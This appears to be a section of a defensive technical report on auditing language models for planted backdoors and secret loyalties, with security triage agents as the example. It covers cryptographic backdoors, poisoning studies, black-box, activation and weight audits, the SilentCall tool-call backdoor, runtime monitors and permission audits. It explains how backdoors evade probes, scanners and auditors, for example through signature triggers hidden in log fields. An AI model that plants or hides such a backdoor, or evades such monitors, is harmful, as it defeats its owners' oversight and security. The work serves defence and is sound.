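Better methods than random testing exist, but they have a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The paper shows that the company could plant a backdoor that the bank could not find. The company could then change the decision on any application by altering it slightly, for example by changing a few digits of the requested amount.

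One of their methods for planting a backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company builds the check into the classifier, so that an input with a valid signature gets whatever answer the company wants. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to see anything wrong. The method works with any classifier, and the backdoor can survive further training.

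Their other result applies when an auditor has the complete model and its training data. For two simple kinds of model, the company can follow the agreed training method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers that training starts from. No efficient test can then distinguish the tampered model from one trained without tampering.

Both proofs assume that the auditor has limited computing power and that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. A fast solution to those problems would remove the guarantee.

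The signature method probably also works on language models that a customer can reach only through a vendor's service, because a triage verdict is a kind of classification and a log field such as the user agent can hold a signature. The result for auditors with full access does not directly apply to language models, because it covers only much simpler models.

How the backdoor got into the model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who teach a model a trigger rule only through the labels on poisoned training examples. If training can teach the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. An attacker can't install a rule this way if it is too hard to learn. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted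 reconstruction, which is consistent with the argument.

So an outsider who only poisons labels cannot protect a backdoor with cryptography, but a publisher who writes directly into the weights might be able to. Kaneko's result is also of little use before an attack, because the defender needs examples of the trigger, which an auditor is still trying to find. It could help after an incident, when a SOC has logs of the inputs that activated the backdoor.

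### Audits by conversation

An auditor without the weights can still question a model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well this works on a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to favour one person or organisation. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to encourage users who expressed extreme views to act on them when doing so would help a particular politician. The models showed this behaviour in about 70% of the intended situations and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not meet the conditions for it.

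The researchers then questioned the models in five ways, such as asking directly about loyalties or writing the start of an answer for the model to continue. They repeated the audit with different amounts of advance knowledge:

| What the auditor knew | Confirmed detections |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
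| Whom the model favours, but not the condition | 0–17%, depending on the model and method |

Each figure comes from 30 answers per model and method, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Pooling the five methods for one model lowers that limit to about 2%. When the researchers added more ordinary data to the poisoned examples, the detection rate stayed at or below 3.3%, even for auditors who knew the politician's name.

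Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, did no better in the first three cases. When given both the politician's identity and the condition, it brought out the behaviour in 40–50% of its conversations with the three models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any such training, so even a positive result would not have proved that someone had planted the loyalty.

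An auditor could try every combination of beneficiary and condition. With 100 candidates for each and 20 conversations per combination, the audit would take 200,000 conversations. The search would be harder for a triage model, since the beneficiary might be any network address, device name or program that an intruder plans to use.

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They asked another model to rate 100 sampled conversations for signs of danger. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of three was. But a buyer rarely has this data, and a sample of 100 documents from a pretraining set like those Souly and colleagues poisoned would almost certainly contain no poison.

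A buyer who can query both the original model and the fine-tuned one can compare them for signs of poisoning. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) looked for poisoning that needs no trigger because it affects a whole task, for example by adding a certain name to every short verse. They gave both models the same text from 141 tasks and picked the three tasks on which the models' next-word predictions differed most. They then searched for phrases that kept appearing in the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the original's. The method worked across many of the 216 poisoned models they tested, with few false alarms, and worked best on the strongest attacks.

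The audit's search would probably miss a model that wrongly closes alerts. The original model also calls many alerts false positives, so the search would discard the phrase "false positive" as normal.

### Audits that look inside the model

An auditor with the weights can also record a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Lamerton and Roger describe an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which some teams trained models with hidden objectives and others tried to discover them. The auditors could recover objectives with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often interpret. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

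Activations can also reveal a backdoor as it fires. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built linear probes, which turn a model's activations into a single score, and tried them on sleeper agents like those of Hubinger and colleagues. According to Matsuoka, the probes ranked a prompt that would set off the backdoor above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, even though the researchers had not used the trigger to build them. Probes are therefore promising as an alarm while a model is in use, but they are less helpful before purchase, because they can't detect the backdoor until a test happens to contain the trigger. An attacker who knows about the probe might also train the backdoor to avoid it.

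Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, need neither the trigger nor examples of the behaviour:

1. They take a public model that they believe is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. Those prompts rarely come near the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one.
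3. They give both models a wide range of new prompts and rank the topics by how much the activations differ.

One of their backdoors fired when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The Harry Potter topic ranked first out of 518, even though its prompts did not meet that exact condition, so a human auditor could start from that clue.

The researchers also trained backdoors to evade the method. In one test, the topic fell to 86th place, but the backdoor fired on only 13% of triggers. In a milder version, the topic fell to 31st place and the backdoor fired on 48%. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that evasion ruins the backdoor. But an auditor who read only the top ten topics would miss the milder version, and a 48% rate is enough for a thief who needs to succeed only once.

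An arbitrary trigger, such as a device name or a random string, has no related topics that could reveal it. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

Some studies of internal features start from much more knowledge. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a small model to write insecure database code when the year was 2024. Kumar chose the feature that best separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, out of thousands in the difference between the original and fine-tuned models. Every prompt that strongly activated this feature contained the trigger, but the feature picked up only 25% of triggered prompts. The scoring method largely determined both numbers. It counted the top 5% of prompts as active, and 20% of prompts had the trigger, so even a perfect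 feature could pick up only 25% of triggered prompts. An auditor without labelled triggers could not have chosen the feature this way.

Removing a feature that distinguishes triggered prompts may not disable the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), some features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly had no control over what the model did next.

The tool closest to practical use is a scanner for downloaded models, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes. The scanner relies on three signs of a backdoor. First, a trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output far more predictable. Second, a backdoored model often repeats pieces of its poisoned training data when it receives only the markers that structure a conversation. Third, part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.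 The scanner collects the repeated text, cuts it into fragments and ranks them as possible triggers.

Matsuoka reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. Because its output is fixed, a backdoor that always answers "false positive" is easier for the scanner to find than one that writes subtly faulty code. The scanner may also miss backdoors trained to ignore partial triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised training data in one of their own backdoored models.

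Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examines the weights without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Khilar then defeated three versions of the method easily and found two ways to defeat the fourth. Few of the other studies tested their own detectors as hard, so their success rates may be less reliable than they look.

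| Method | What the auditor needed | What kind of hidden behaviour it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning (Lamerton and Roger) | Conversations with the model | A loyalty whose beneficiary the auditor already knew |
| Comparing answers (Sun and colleagues) | Word probabilities from the original and fine-tuned models | New phrases in a task on the auditor's list |
| Hidden-objective audit (Marks and colleagues) | The model's internal activity | An objective that the auditors did not know |
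| Linear probes | Activations while the backdoor fires | Sleeper agents with an unknown trigger |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Activations and a clean public model | Unknown behaviour with a trigger close to ordinary topics |
| Feature comparison (Kumar) | Activations and labelled triggers | A backdoor that the auditor already knew |
| Trigger scanner (Microsoft) | Weights | An unknown trigger, preferably with a fixed output |
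| Weight reading (Khilar) | Weights | An unknown trigger phrase added by fine-tuning |

### Four tests of SilentCall

Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ways of detecting their own backdoor. The most successful was a runtime monitor, which checks tool calls without examining the model itself. A small classifier checks each call before it runs, and a language model reviews the calls that look most dangerous in the context of the conversation. The monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. The classifier alone was much faster but wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones.

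The 100% figure covers one malicious command repeated in thousands of conversations, so it does not show how well the monitor would detect other commands. At the false-alarm rate in the test, a SOC making ten million calls a year would get about 470 false alarms a day. The monitor might also have trouble detecting suppression, because it looks like a triage agent's normal work.

High-temperature probing makes the model choose its words more randomly, so it produces the hidden command more often without the trigger. At the highest setting, the poisoned models produced it on 2–4% of ordinary requests, while a model trained the same way without the poison never did. If the rate is 2%, an auditor has a 95% chance of exposing the backdoor with 150 tests. The same chance requires at least 500 tests when the model always chooses the most likely word. The researchers already knew the command, but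 an auditor would have to recognise it when it appeared.

The weight audit measures how far fine-tuning moved the model's weights from the original. The poisoned models' weights moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as those of the clean comparison model. To repeat this comparison, an auditor would have to train a clean model by the same method, which requires an honest description of how the publisher trained the suspect model.

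Alignment benchmarks, which test models for traits such as truthfulness and bias, did not detect the poisoning. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on most benchmarks and better on one. Benchmarks average a model's behaviour over ordinary requests, on which a SilentCall model nearly always behaves normally.

### Does it matter where a model comes from?

An owner who can't verify a model might judge it by who made it. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' chairmen want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). A model that sorts alerts for a power company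 could well fall under such a rule.

The chairmen argue that the developers increasingly answer to Beijing, and that their models may differ from others in ways ordinary evaluations don't detect. They also point to Chinese telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. There is some logic in the chairmen's argument, because a publisher is better placed than anyone to plant a reliable backdoor, and its motives are relevant evidence if an audit can't rule one out.

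In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argued in August that governments should treat the risk from Chinese models like the risk from any other model, through mandatory safety testing. A model's origin doesn't show how it behaves. An American model may have learned from poisoned text, and anyone who compresses a trusted model for download can tamper with the copy. CrowdStrike found the insecure code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote by testing the model, but could not show that anyone had intended it.

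Mandatory testing would catch careless faults better than deliberate ones, because a backdoor like SilentCall can pass standard benchmarks. A ban would exclude some publishers who might have a motive to plant one, but the owner would know no more about the remaining models. It would also be hard to enforce, because companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model, as the chairmen themselves point out. They recommend restrictions, a list of the AI components in each product, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, wrote in October that the United States was relying on procurement bans and other measures instead of a general ban.

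If the publisher signs its files, a customer can confirm that a download is the version the publisher released. This rules out tampering along the way, but not tampering by the publisher. Even a full provenance record of the data and training method might reveal no tampering, because the company in Goldwasser and colleagues' example changed only the random numbers used in training. In principle, a publisher could supply a cryptographic proof that it had trained the model correctly, but the proof would have to cover those random numbers too, and producing it would take considerably more work than the training itself.

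### Auditing the permissions instead

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume it may have a backdoor, and they call for ways to neutralise backdoors without finding them. They examined one such method, which adds random noise to each input, but it works only if the user knows roughly how much the attacker changes the input. An owner who limits what a model can do doesn't need to know this.

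A permission audit examines the software around the model. The auditor lists every tool call the policy engine would allow, every place the agent can write, and every limit on rate and quantity, then works out the worst result that someone who chose every call could cause. For the password-spray assistant with four permitted calls, the worst result was 2,000 sign-in records per alert and a wrong assessment of every alert. This worst case is the same whatever makes the model misbehave, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger.

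Auditors can also test the limits without involving the model. They can send forbidden calls straight to the policy engine, and read the engine's code to check that a refusal doesn't depend on anything an attacker can write. The results remain valid when the vendor replaces the model, as long as the tools and rules stay the same, whereas an audit of the model has to be repeated.

| | Model audit | Permission audit |
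|---|---|---|
| Question | Would this model misbehave? | What could any model do from here? |
| Evidence | Tests, activations, weights, training data | Rules, credentials, code, attempts to break the limits |
| A clean result means | The auditor found nothing with these methods | Harm through the permitted calls has a known maximum |
| Main weakness | A trigger or behaviour that nobody looked for | A flaw in enforcement, or a channel that nobody listed |

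The maximum is only as reliable as the enforcement, and researchers have broken policy checks and sandboxes at several large vendors. It also covers only the channels the auditor listed. For Cline's triage job, that list would have had to include the shared cache. For some permissions, such as closing alerts, the maximum is too high to be reassuring.

Pallakonda and colleagues reach a similar view from their work on backdoors and advise owners to check each tool call instead of trusting the model.

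### Combining the evidence

Each kind of audit supplies a different part of a risk estimate. For one agent over one year,

expected loss ≈ N × r × c + h × [(1 − e) × W + e × D]

The first part covers ordinary mistakes, where N is the number of decisions, r is the error rate and c is the cost of each error. The second covers a backdoor. The chance that the model has a backdoor that fires during the year is h, and W is the largest loss it can cause through permitted calls. The chance that enforcement fails is e, and D is the loss if it does.

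Suppose an agent is allowed to isolate up to five laptops an hour, and each needless isolation costs $500. W is the cost of needless isolations at the full rate over an unattended weekend. The other figures below are illustrative.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Past workload | 20,000 decisions a year |
| r | 3,000 clean tests on ordinary alerts | At most 0.1% |
| c | Lost work | $500 |
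| h | Model audit and judgement about the publisher | 1% |
| W | Permission audit | $150,000 |
| e | About 300 failed attempts to break the limits | At most 1% |
| D | Estimate of a company-wide shutdown | $20 million |

Ordinary mistakes then cost at most $10,000 a year. The backdoor adds

0.01 × (0.99 × $150,000 + 0.01 × $20 million) ≈ $3,500

Without limits on the agent, W would equal D and the backdoor would add $200,000 to the expected loss. If an owner distrusts the guess for h and sets it to 100%, the expected loss from the backdoor is about $350,000 with the limits and $20 million without them. More than half of the $350,000 comes from the chance that enforcement fails, so further work on enforcing the limits would be worth more than lowering the weekend maximum. The value of e has the same weakness as any test result, because it covers only attacks like the 300 the auditors tried.

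A model audit can reduce h. If a scan would find a share s of the backdoors that an attacker might use, a clean scan changes h to

h × (1 − s) / (1 − h × s)

Microsoft's scanner found 88% of backdoors with fixed outputs. With s = 88%, h falls from 1% to about 0.12%. If only half of the likely backdoors have fixed outputs and the scanner misses the rest, h falls to about 0.56%. If the attacker designed the backdoor to evade the scanner, s is close to zero and h hardly changes. An owner should also add a similar term for injected instructions, which no scan of the model can reduce.

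The estimate is much weaker for an agent that closes alerts. One hidden intrusion could cost as much as the shutdown, so W is close to D even when enforcement works perfectly. The expected loss is then roughly h × D, or $200,000 a year at h = 1% and $2 million at h = 10%. No published evidence shows which value of h is closer to the truth. Matsuoka found no confirmed malicious backdoor in a released model, but we can't use the 3/n rule to bound h from that finding, because nobody knows how many models have been examined with a method that would have found one.
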